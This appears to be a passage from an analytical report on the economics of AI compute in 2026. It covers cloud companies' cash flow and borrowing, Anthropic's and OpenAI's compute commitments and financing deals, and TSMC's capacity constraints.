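| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Crossing that Epoch AI projected |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5bn | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1bn | Q1 2027 |
| Oracle | −$5.4bn | Already crossed |
| Meta | −$2.1bn | Q3 2027 |
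| Microsoft | +$18.6bn | Q3 2028 |
| All five | −$31.5bn | Q3 2026 |

The companies define free cash flow slightly differently. Meta, for instance, also subtracts repayments on some of its leases. These differences are almost certainly too small to turn the total positive. Leaving out the $5.2 billion fine that Alphabet paid to the European Union in the quarter would not help much either.

A single quarter can still mislead, because cash flow is seasonal and Amazon collects much of its cash at the end of the year. Over twelve months, Amazon (2026) reports free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, but by Fitzgerald's count the four companies excluding Oracle still had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this quarter was Alphabet's second in a row with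 negative free cash flow, so Alphabet turned negative three quarters earlier than its own trend implied, and Meta did so a year earlier than its trend implied.

All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet bought $51.4 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter but deducted $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit. If servers lasted three years instead of six, their annual depreciation would double. The investor Michael Burry and others have argued that the companies overestimate the equipment's useful life. For now, the rents for Oracle's old chips are evidence against this, though they partly reflect the shortage and could fall when it ends.

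### Bonds, shares and leases

The companies now depend on outside money to keep raising capex. According to FactSet, new debt rose from 9% of the five companies' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026, and their total debt reached about $700 billion. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies.

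Most of the large cloud companies could borrow much more, since all except Oracle have total debt of roughly one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle spent 174% of its operating cash flow on capex in its last financial year, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), and in July S&P cut its credit rating to one step above junk. Lenders' demand for the companies' debt may also be starting to weaken. In March, investors bid for 3.2 times as many Amazon bonds as were on offer, but at a later $25 billion sale they bid for only 2.5 times as many.

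Alphabet has gone back to selling shares after years of buying them back. In June 2026 it arranged to raise $84.75 billion, the largest share sale ever by a listed company. Just over half is for general purposes such as AI capex, and most of the rest covers taxes on employees' share awards. In the third quarter Alphabet raised $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from bonds, together more than four times its cash shortfall. It will need the surplus soon, since its guidance implies capex of $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter.

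Companies can also sign long leases for data centers that others build. Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will rent the buildings when they open in 2028 and 2029. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease commitments that do not yet count as debt on their balance sheets. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet alone has $1.08 trillion of commitments for equipment, energy, leases and other purchases, some of which run past 2031. That is more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate. Such contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, because Alphabet has to pay for many of these things whether it needs them or not. For the same reason, a fall in demand would cause losses, whereas a company without such commitments could spend less.

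The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when the money can return to where it came from. Amazon, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic and also rents computing to it, so trouble at Anthropic could reduce both Amazon's sales and the value of its investment. The Bank estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, and equals about five years of capex at the 2026 level.

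The Bank is concerned that stress in one area has become more likely to spread to others, though it is not predicting a crash. It found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far and that the UK's financial system had been resilient. Because the cloud companies now need lenders, a shock that began in, say, government bonds could make borrowing more expensive and slow the construction of data centers, even if customers still wanted all the computing they could get. Government bond yields in several advanced economies are already near their highest in two decades, and the Bank thinks that AI investment may itself be pushing up interest rates.

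### If capex levels off

Capex has grown about 1.7× a year and performance per dollar 1.49× a year. The product, 2.5×, matches the growth Epoch AI observes in the new supply of AI chips. The match is partly luck, because capex also pays for buildings and ordinary servers, and the cloud companies are not the only buyers of AI chips. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of what would happen if spending stopped growing.

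Vanguard reports analysts' consensus forecast that capex will rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. The last column of the table shows the growth in capex multiplied by 1.49.

| Year | Capex | Growth in capex | Implied growth in new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777bn | 1.87× | 2.8× |
| 2027 | $1.1tn | 1.42× | 2.1× |
| 2028 | $1.2tn | 1.09× | 1.6× |
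| 2029 | $1.1tn | 0.92× | 1.4× |
| 2030 | $1.2tn | 1.09× | 1.6× |

The figure for 2026 is probably too high, because higher memory prices absorb some of the extra money. From 2028, new supply would grow only about 1.5× a year, with nearly all of that growth coming from better chips. The industry would deliver about 8 times as much computing capacity in 2030 as in 2026, compared with 39 times if supply kept growing 2.5× a year.

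Once training runs stop getting longer, the largest runs would have to more than triple their share of all chips every year, instead of doubling it, to sustain fivefold growth in training compute.

The consensus has a poor record, however. In January, analysts expected AI capex of about $485 billion for 2026, and by July they expected about $730 billion, according to The Next Web. If the forecast for 2027 proved equally wrong, spending would reach about $1.65 trillion. FactSet also notes that analysts have kept postponing the year in which they expect growth to peak. The companies themselves give figures only for the current year, so the forecasts may be flat after 2027 because analysts lack information about those years.

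The stronger argument for a slowdown is that the companies' cash is limited. If capex kept growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, capex would reach 1.9 times operating cash flow two years after overtaking it, and outsiders would have to supply nearly half of the money. If capex leveled off at a third above operating cash flow, cash flow would catch up in about a year and a half. S&P similarly expects its six hyperscalers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029, and assumes that capex growth will slow around 2028. A slowdown around then seems likely unless AI revenue makes cash flow grow much faster, but spending could well level off above $1.2 trillion.

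### How much investment would be worthwhile

Economic models can also suggest that the companies are spending far too little. GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, links AI investment to economic growth. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of the economy's tasks, which raises output, and some of that output pays for more compute. The model calculates how a planner would divide output between consumption and investment to make people as well off as possible over time. In the results, the planner invests many times what companies spend today.

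The world's workers are paid roughly $60 trillion a year. If AI could eventually do nearly all of their work, having that AI one year sooner would be worth about $60 trillion, so it would make sense to spend another $1 trillion for even a 2% chance of getting it a year sooner.

The planner in GATE counts benefits to everyone, though, while a cloud company receives only what its customers pay. In the basic version of the model, the planner also knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. Investors do not know this, and some doubt that more compute will automate most work. GATE is a reason to think that very large investments could be good for society, but it is little evidence that Amazon's shareholders would get their money back.

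When returns are uncertain, it can be better to invest in steps, even if investing everything at once looks profitable. Suppose a company can invest $1 trillion in AI, and each dollar returns $1.60 if demand is strong and $0.60 if it is weak, with equal chances. Investing everything now yields an expected profit of $100 billion. The company could instead invest $200 billion now, see within a year how strong demand is, and invest the other $800 billion only if it is strong. If the delay reduces the return on the later investment by 10%, to $1.44 per dollar, the expected profit is $20 billion from the first step plus half of $352 billion from the second, or $196 billion in total. This is higher because the company avoids most of the loss if demand is weak. Investing in steps remains more profitable on average as long as the delay reduces the later return by less than a quarter.

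A cloud company that waits a year to buy chips gets about 50% more computing for the same money, because chips improve. But customers who can't get capacity in the meantime may sign long contracts with a rival. Old chips are renting at a premium, so companies probably lose a lot by waiting at the moment, which helps to explain why their spending has risen so much each year.

Companies can keep some flexibility by securing land, power and buildings first and ordering chips, which cost more and age faster, closer to the opening date. Long-term contracts reduce that flexibility. Alphabet's commitments include $924 billion of future purchases, which secure its supplies for years but will be hard to cancel if demand is weak.

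## How Anthropic and OpenAI pay for compute

The large cloud companies depend heavily on two customers, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Both labs have agreed to buy far more compute than their current revenue can cover, because they expect that revenue to keep growing. A lab trains a model with more compute than its last one, and customers pay more for the better model. Investors, lenders and suppliers take the extra revenue as evidence that the lab can afford a larger contract, and the lab trains its next model on the new capacity.

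### Revenue and compute spending by year

So far, revenue has grown about as fast as spending. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. Compute spending has grown 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

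| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs' run rate | about $2bn | about $7bn | $30bn | $105bn (August) |
| Anthropic's run rate | – | $1bn | $9bn | $65bn (July) |
| OpenAI's run rate | – | about $6bn | about $21bn | $50bn (November) |
| Anthropic's compute spending | $0.4bn | – | about $7bn | about $19bn (to September) |
| OpenAI's compute spending | – | – | $16bn | about $50bn (full-year plan) |

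OpenAI's run rates for 2024 and 2025 are the combined figure minus Anthropic's. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for the $50 billion plan.

Anthropic can pay for its compute much more easily than OpenAI can. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion and that compute cost 58% of that. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at 1.7 times OpenAI's, so OpenAI's was about $10 billion. If OpenAI spreads its $50 billion in compute spending evenly over the year, it spent $12.5 billion that quarter, or about 125% of its revenue.

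A lab with less compute can still earn more. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, helped by its programming tools, although its cloud bill was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025.

### What more compute buys

Labs keep buying compute partly because they can predict how much it will improve a model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Researchers then test it on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −ln p, and a lower average loss means better predictions. Loss falls with training compute roughly according to

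L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no model could remove because text is never fully predictable, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. If α is 0.15, a fivefold increase in compute reduces the removable part, L − E, by 21%, because 5^(−0.15) is about 0.79. Researchers can fit this curve to small runs and extend it to one that costs a thousand times as much, so a lab knows roughly what loss to expect before it commits the money. It can't read off the curve how much customers will pay for the result.

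The formula also implies diminishing returns. If compute grows fivefold every year, each year removes about a fifth of a smaller remainder, so the loss should fall more slowly each year. Instead, the loss of OpenAI's recent models has fallen faster. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used these data to calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

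Better methods or better training data must account for nearly all of this acceleration, because growth in compute can't explain it. In the formula, loss falls at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. If compute grew fivefold a year before, it would have had to grow by 5^7, or about 78,000-fold, a year to make loss fall seven times as fast. Some of the acceleration may also be specific to the test, since a model that trains on more code will improve more on code than on other text.

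As long as customers pay for better models, better training methods make chips more attractive to buy, because a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss lets each chip do the training work of two. A lab could instead use the method to train an equally good model with fewer chips, but labs compete to have the best model. Finding better methods also takes compute. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

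### Anthropic's bills and its share sale

Anthropic rents nearly all the compute it uses. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By November its leases and purchase commitments totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

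Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that about $448 billion of this is due before the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year. If compute continued to take 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter pace. Its revenue grew twelvefold in the past year, so that would be a modest goal, but most of its customers pay by use. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers can leave at any time, and Anthropic would still owe its compute bills.

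Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) attributes the slowdown partly to models that customers liked less than their predecessors, and expects that growth has since picked up.

Committing to too little compute is also expensive. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accused some competitors of "YOLO-ing", or spending recklessly. Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* argues that Anthropic had misjudged demand itself and would suffer for it. Anthropic's third-quarter results support this argument. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half of its bill for the quarter, on short-term contracts at prices well above those in its long-term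 contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because of these purchases and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

Anthropic could also lose some of this stopgap capacity at short notice. It rents compute from SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. That is nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice starting in early 2027, before most of the replacement capacity opens. Anthropic also has $213.8 billion of arrangements that include termination rights or depend on a supplier first obtaining financing, buildings or permits.

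Anthropic improved its financial position by going public in November. The day before it set the price, Anthropic and existing shareholders planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Strong demand raised this to 980 million shares at $83, and the banks then used their option to sell 147 million more. The sale raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Seven of its suppliers and partners (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

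Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. With the new money it has about $264 billion, enough to pay almost three fifths of the commitments due by the end of 2030 before counting any revenue. Even if it grew more slowly than expected, Anthropic could probably pay its compute bills for two years or more.

### OpenAI's stalled autumn

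OpenAI has much less room to miss its revenue targets. Its revenue run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its target (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In October, it still expected the rate to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

Customers' reactions to two models seem to explain most of the change. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and customers liked it. Revenue in the third quarter was almost 50% higher than in the second. GPT-6.2 followed in mid-November to a cool reception. Early testers found it hard to work with, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was very smart but conceded that OpenAI had much to do to make its models easier to use. But revenue had been flat for some weeks before that release, so competition from Anthropic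 and Google probably played a part too.

Huxiu reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has lowered the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. The full $20 billion would cover half of the cash it expects to use in 2027. OpenAI hopes to go public in the first half of 2027, but it would be selling shares soon after its growth stopped.

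The flat figures cover only two months and come from unnamed sources. OpenAI also has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users, and its advertising business has grown from $2 billion to $3 billion a year, though advertising is still only 6% of revenue. The company points to advertising and cybersecurity products as sources of growth, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

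This revenue has to support very large spending plans. In August OpenAI expected to spend about $750 billion on compute by 2030, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. If that includes the $50 billion for 2026, OpenAI would spend an average of $175 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, or three and a half times its current revenue. A better model could restart growth within months, as GPT-6 did. If none does, OpenAI will probably have to delay some of this spending.

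### The $34.5 billion chip loan, step by step

Anthropic has also arranged to use chips it could not have bought outright. In 2026, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, a deal that Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines.

1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. A separate company, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money. Funds that the investment firm Apollo manages lead the lenders, along with Blackstone and several banks.
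3. The company buys the chips, already mounted in racks, and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
5. Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google and earns money on each one, promises to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

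AI XPV Platform exists only for this business, so lenders can see exactly which payments and racks back the debt, and Broadcom can cap what it might owe. The debt comes in three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6bn | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Yes |
| A2 (senior) | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B (junior) | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

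If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. Money from a sale goes first to the senior lenders, and the junior lenders receive only what is left. If the sale doesn't fully repay the senior lenders, Broadcom pays the rest, reportedly up to $29 billion.

The next table shows what each party would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. This is a simplification, because the lenders pay out in stages and Anthropic will have repaid part of the debt before the last racks arrive.

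| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $0 | $0 | $2.5bn |
| $20bn | $10bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| $10bn | $20bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| Nothing | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

The senior lenders are safe unless the racks become almost worthless or Broadcom can't pay. They mostly take on Broadcom's credit risk, and their interest rates reflect it. If the A2 lenders demanded 8.5%, as the junior lenders do, annual interest would be $660 million higher. Epoch AI treats the 2.75-point difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the A2 rate is also lower for another reason: the A2 lenders are repaid before the junior ones.

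A later default would probably cost less. If Anthropic repaid all three classes evenly and defaulted after two years, it would still owe $20.7 billion. If the resale value of chips falls in line with the 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, the racks would be worth about 45% of their original price, or $15.5 billion. Broadcom would pay about $2.5 billion, and the junior lenders would lose the remaining $2.7 billion. But if Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, other labs would be giving up chips too, and the racks would sell for much less.

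### Data centers on Google's credit

The chips also need buildings. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the buildings and provide the capacity to Anthropic. Lenders lent the money before the buildings existed, and Google has promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

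TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, is developing Lake Mariner, one of the five sites. It borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and has to finish the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or make a final payment toward the debt. In return for this backing, Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf.

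Google's promise takes effect only when a lease begins, so until then lenders rely on TeraWulf to finish on time. This may explain why they charge 2 percentage points more than the A2 lenders do for the chips, even though Google is one of the richest companies in the world.

### Whose credit the lenders rely on

Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. When Anthropic announced the building program in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue. Investors still lent nearly $50 billion for the program and arranged much of this before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. They also lent $4.5 billion without any promise from Broadcom. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone call the chip loan the first in a series that will finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs by 2028. If the early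 loans perform well, later ones should be easier to arrange.

A less reassuring interpretation of the same facts is that suppliers are supporting their own sales. Suppliers back all but $4.5 billion (9%) of the $50 billion, so the deals mostly show that investors trust Broadcom and Google. Such loans, called vendor-backed debt, let a supplier book a sale now but expose it to a possible loss later. Telecom equipment makers did something similar for their customers in the 1990s.

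These arrangements also expose many companies to the same risk. If demand for AI fell sharply and Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom would lose orders for new TPUs while having to compensate the lenders for the old ones. Google and Amazon would both lose cloud revenue and part of the value of their Anthropic shares. Anthropic has promised Google $121.3 billion in cloud revenue. Google would also have to cover Fluidstack's rent.

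Other support could shrink when Anthropic needed it most, because Google can make $30 billion of its funding for the company conditional on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic can also cover chip rent with up to $42 billion in notes owed to Broadcom. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so the balance would double in about eight years if Anthropic paid none of it down.

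Cloud executives similarly distinguish a customer's credit from a lab's prospects. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in a sponsored article in The Information that capital markets will always finance contracts with "investment-grade" customers. Robbins has an interest in encouraging lenders, but his condition matters because young labs with large commitments and short financial records need an established company to vouch for them.

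Epoch AI's view seems right for 2026 and 2027, because investors have already committed much of the money for that capacity. The deals are weaker evidence for later years. At the first loan's price of up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts of chips would cost as much as $690 billion. If Broadcom backed the same 87% of that debt, it would have promised to cover as much as $600 billion. At that scale, either lenders would have to rely on the labs' own revenue or more suppliers would have to take on the risk.

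### A growing share of the world's chips

OpenAI is the clearest example of a lab that has taken a larger share of the world's chips. Its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, while the world's installed stock about tripled in 2025. Its data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew faster than power use because OpenAI's chips also improved.

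Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and passing 80% before the end of the fifth. The world's stock may grow more slowly, since new supply has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024.

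| Growth of the world's stock | Share reaches 40% | Share reaches 50% | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 2.5× a year | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |

Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to reach 80% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta own about a third of it and use much of that for their own models, advertising and recommendations. Chinese companies and smaller developers need chips too. If the two labs can't get much more than half of the total, they will reach that limit between late 2027 and early 2029.

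After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep compute growing 4× a year, the industry would have to raise capex about 2.7× a year, because chips improve 1.49× a year and 4/1.49 is about 2.7. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, capex would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's economic output, so capex would equal about 7% of it in 2029 and nearly a fifth in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

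OpenAI's plans imply that its computing capacity will grow more slowly. It has told investors that it wants 30 gigawatts by 2030, 16 times what it had at the end of 2025, or growth of 1.7× a year. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, OpenAI's computing capacity would grow about 2.4× a year, compared with 4× until now. Much of that growth comes early. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, which is how Epoch AI interprets its forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts, capacity would grow only about 1.9× a year from 2028 to 2030. OpenAI could still raise these plans, as it did in August with its spending forecast.

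### Training and inference compete for the same chips

A lab also has to divide its chips between training and inference. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill, under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Its revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion, or at least $5.50 for every dollar it spent on inference.

When chips are scarce, AI companies have a strong incentive to move some of them from training to inference. The next customer probably brings in less revenue than the average one, but inference earns revenue immediately, while a training run pays off months later, if at all.

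Chips are currently scarce. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

More efficient inference relieves some of the pressure. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

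If demand grows even faster, a smaller share of compute will be left for training. Suppose a lab quadruples its compute in a year, but the share it needs for customers rises from a third to a half. The compute left for research and training then only triples. The lab could still make its largest training run four or five times as big by running fewer experiments, but it would then have fewer chances to find better methods. Such methods seem to have contributed more than compute to the recent gains in pretraining.

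## Why TSMC and the memory makers expand more slowly than demand

Labs and cloud companies can raise tens of billions of dollars in a few months, but they depend on TSMC for processors and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All four suppliers have expanded since 2023 and still can't make as much as their customers want.

### From a packaging shortage to a wafer shortage

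The first shortage was in advanced packaging. CoWoS, TSMC's version, places a processor and its memory stacks on a thin piece of silicon that carries the fine wires between them. Few products needed this before the AI boom, so TSMC had little capacity for it. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the company could meet only about 80% of demand and expected the shortage to ease in about 18 months. It has now lasted more than three years.

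Analysts roughly estimate that TSMC's CoWoS packaging output rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 75,000 two years later, or 2.2× a year. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk that output will reach at least 200,000 a month. If TSMC reaches that level at the end of 2027, growth will have slowed to 1.6× a year. The supply of AI computing power could then keep growing 2.5× a year only if the computing power per packaged wafer grew about 1.5× a year.

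On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that packaging capacity was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed a rival packaging technology from Intel, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy the processors from TSMC.

Since then, the processors themselves have become scarce too. By September 2026, TSMC was short of CoWoS and of capacity at 3 and 2 nanometers (nm), its two newest manufacturing generations, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a generation once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm. 张's *台积电法说会* (2026) lists four upcoming 3 nm factories.

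| 3 nm factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona (second factory) | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan (an additional one) | First half of 2028 |
| Japan (second factory) | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work, and it expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. It has nearly 20 factories under construction.

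Demand is growing too. In July an analyst guessed that customers wanted 30% to 50% more chips made with 3 nm and newer processes than TSMC could supply, and asked whether the real figure was higher. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave no number but called the gap "very big".

Accounts of TSMC's latest earnings call, on October 15, differ on whether the shortage will get worse. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. In both accounts, TSMC does not seem to expect its new factories to end the shortage in 2027.

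### TSMC can afford to spend more

TSMC's capex has grown much more slowly than that of the cloud companies that use its chips. The forecasts of TSMC's 2027 spending come from Bloomberg's survey, Goldman Sachs and UBS, as reported by 张.

| Year | TSMC's capex | Large cloud companies' capex | TSMC's as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $30bn | $154bn | 20% |
| 2024 | $30bn | $241bn | 12% |
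| 2025 | $41bn | $416bn | 10% |
| 2026 | $60–64bn | $777bn | 8% |
| 2027 (forecasts) | $75–90bn | about $1.1tn | 7–8% |

The two columns cover different kinds of spending, since TSMC also builds factories for phone and car chips, and the cloud companies also pay for buildings and memory. Still, the cloud companies' spending quintupled in three years while TSMC's only doubled. On October 15, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital spending budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

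TSMC has enough money to expand faster. In the third quarter, its capex was NT$443 billion, less than half its operating cash flow of about NT$920 billion. It also held $126 billion in cash and securities. By contrast, the five large cloud companies together spent more than they took in during roughly the same period.

TSMC has raised its spending somewhat relative to its sales. Capex was around 30% of revenue over the past three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, and the 2026 budget works out to about 35%. But some of the increase buys no extra capacity. When the company raised its budget in July, Wei gave growing demand as the main reason and higher prices for chipmaking machines as the second.

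### Who pays if TSMC guesses wrong

A new factory takes two to three years to build. In January 2026 Wei told analysts that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, so TSMC was investing for 2028 and 2029. Developing a new generation of technology and bringing it to high-volume production takes five to seven years.

TSMC then has to keep the factory busy for many years, because most of its costs are fixed and barely fall when orders do. The later years matter most for profit, since the machines still work after TSMC has written off their cost. TechSoda links TSMC's hopes for higher margins to 3 nm equipment being fully written off in late 2026. If TSMC built too much capacity, it would have to cut prices in those later years.

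In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), Ben Thompson argues that TSMC has protected itself at its customers' expense. He points out that TSMC's capex fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT had set off the AI boom, and calls the company a brake on AI construction. Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational, but it shifts risk to the cloud companies. If TSMC builds too little, they lose potential revenue, and this loss is harder to see than an empty factory.

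The newspaper-seller rule shows how much the two sides' interests differ. Under this rule, a company should build enough capacity to meet demand with a probability of u/(u + o), where u is the loss on a missing unit of capacity and o is the loss on an idle one. In the third quarter, TSMC earned a gross profit of $66 on every $100 of sales, and the other $34 covered production costs. If all of those costs are fixed, u is $66 and o is $34 for each $100 of potential sales, so TSMC should build enough to meet demand with a probability of 66%.

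Suppose that chip designers, cloud companies and labs earn another $300 of profit on the products that contain those $100 of wafers. A single company that owned the whole chain would lose $366 on each missing unit and $34 on each idle one. It would build enough to run short only about 8% of the time, whereas TSMC, acting in its own shareholders' interest, would run short about a third of the time. The $300 is hypothetical, but whenever customers earn a profit on TSMC's chips, TSMC has a reason to build less than they would like.

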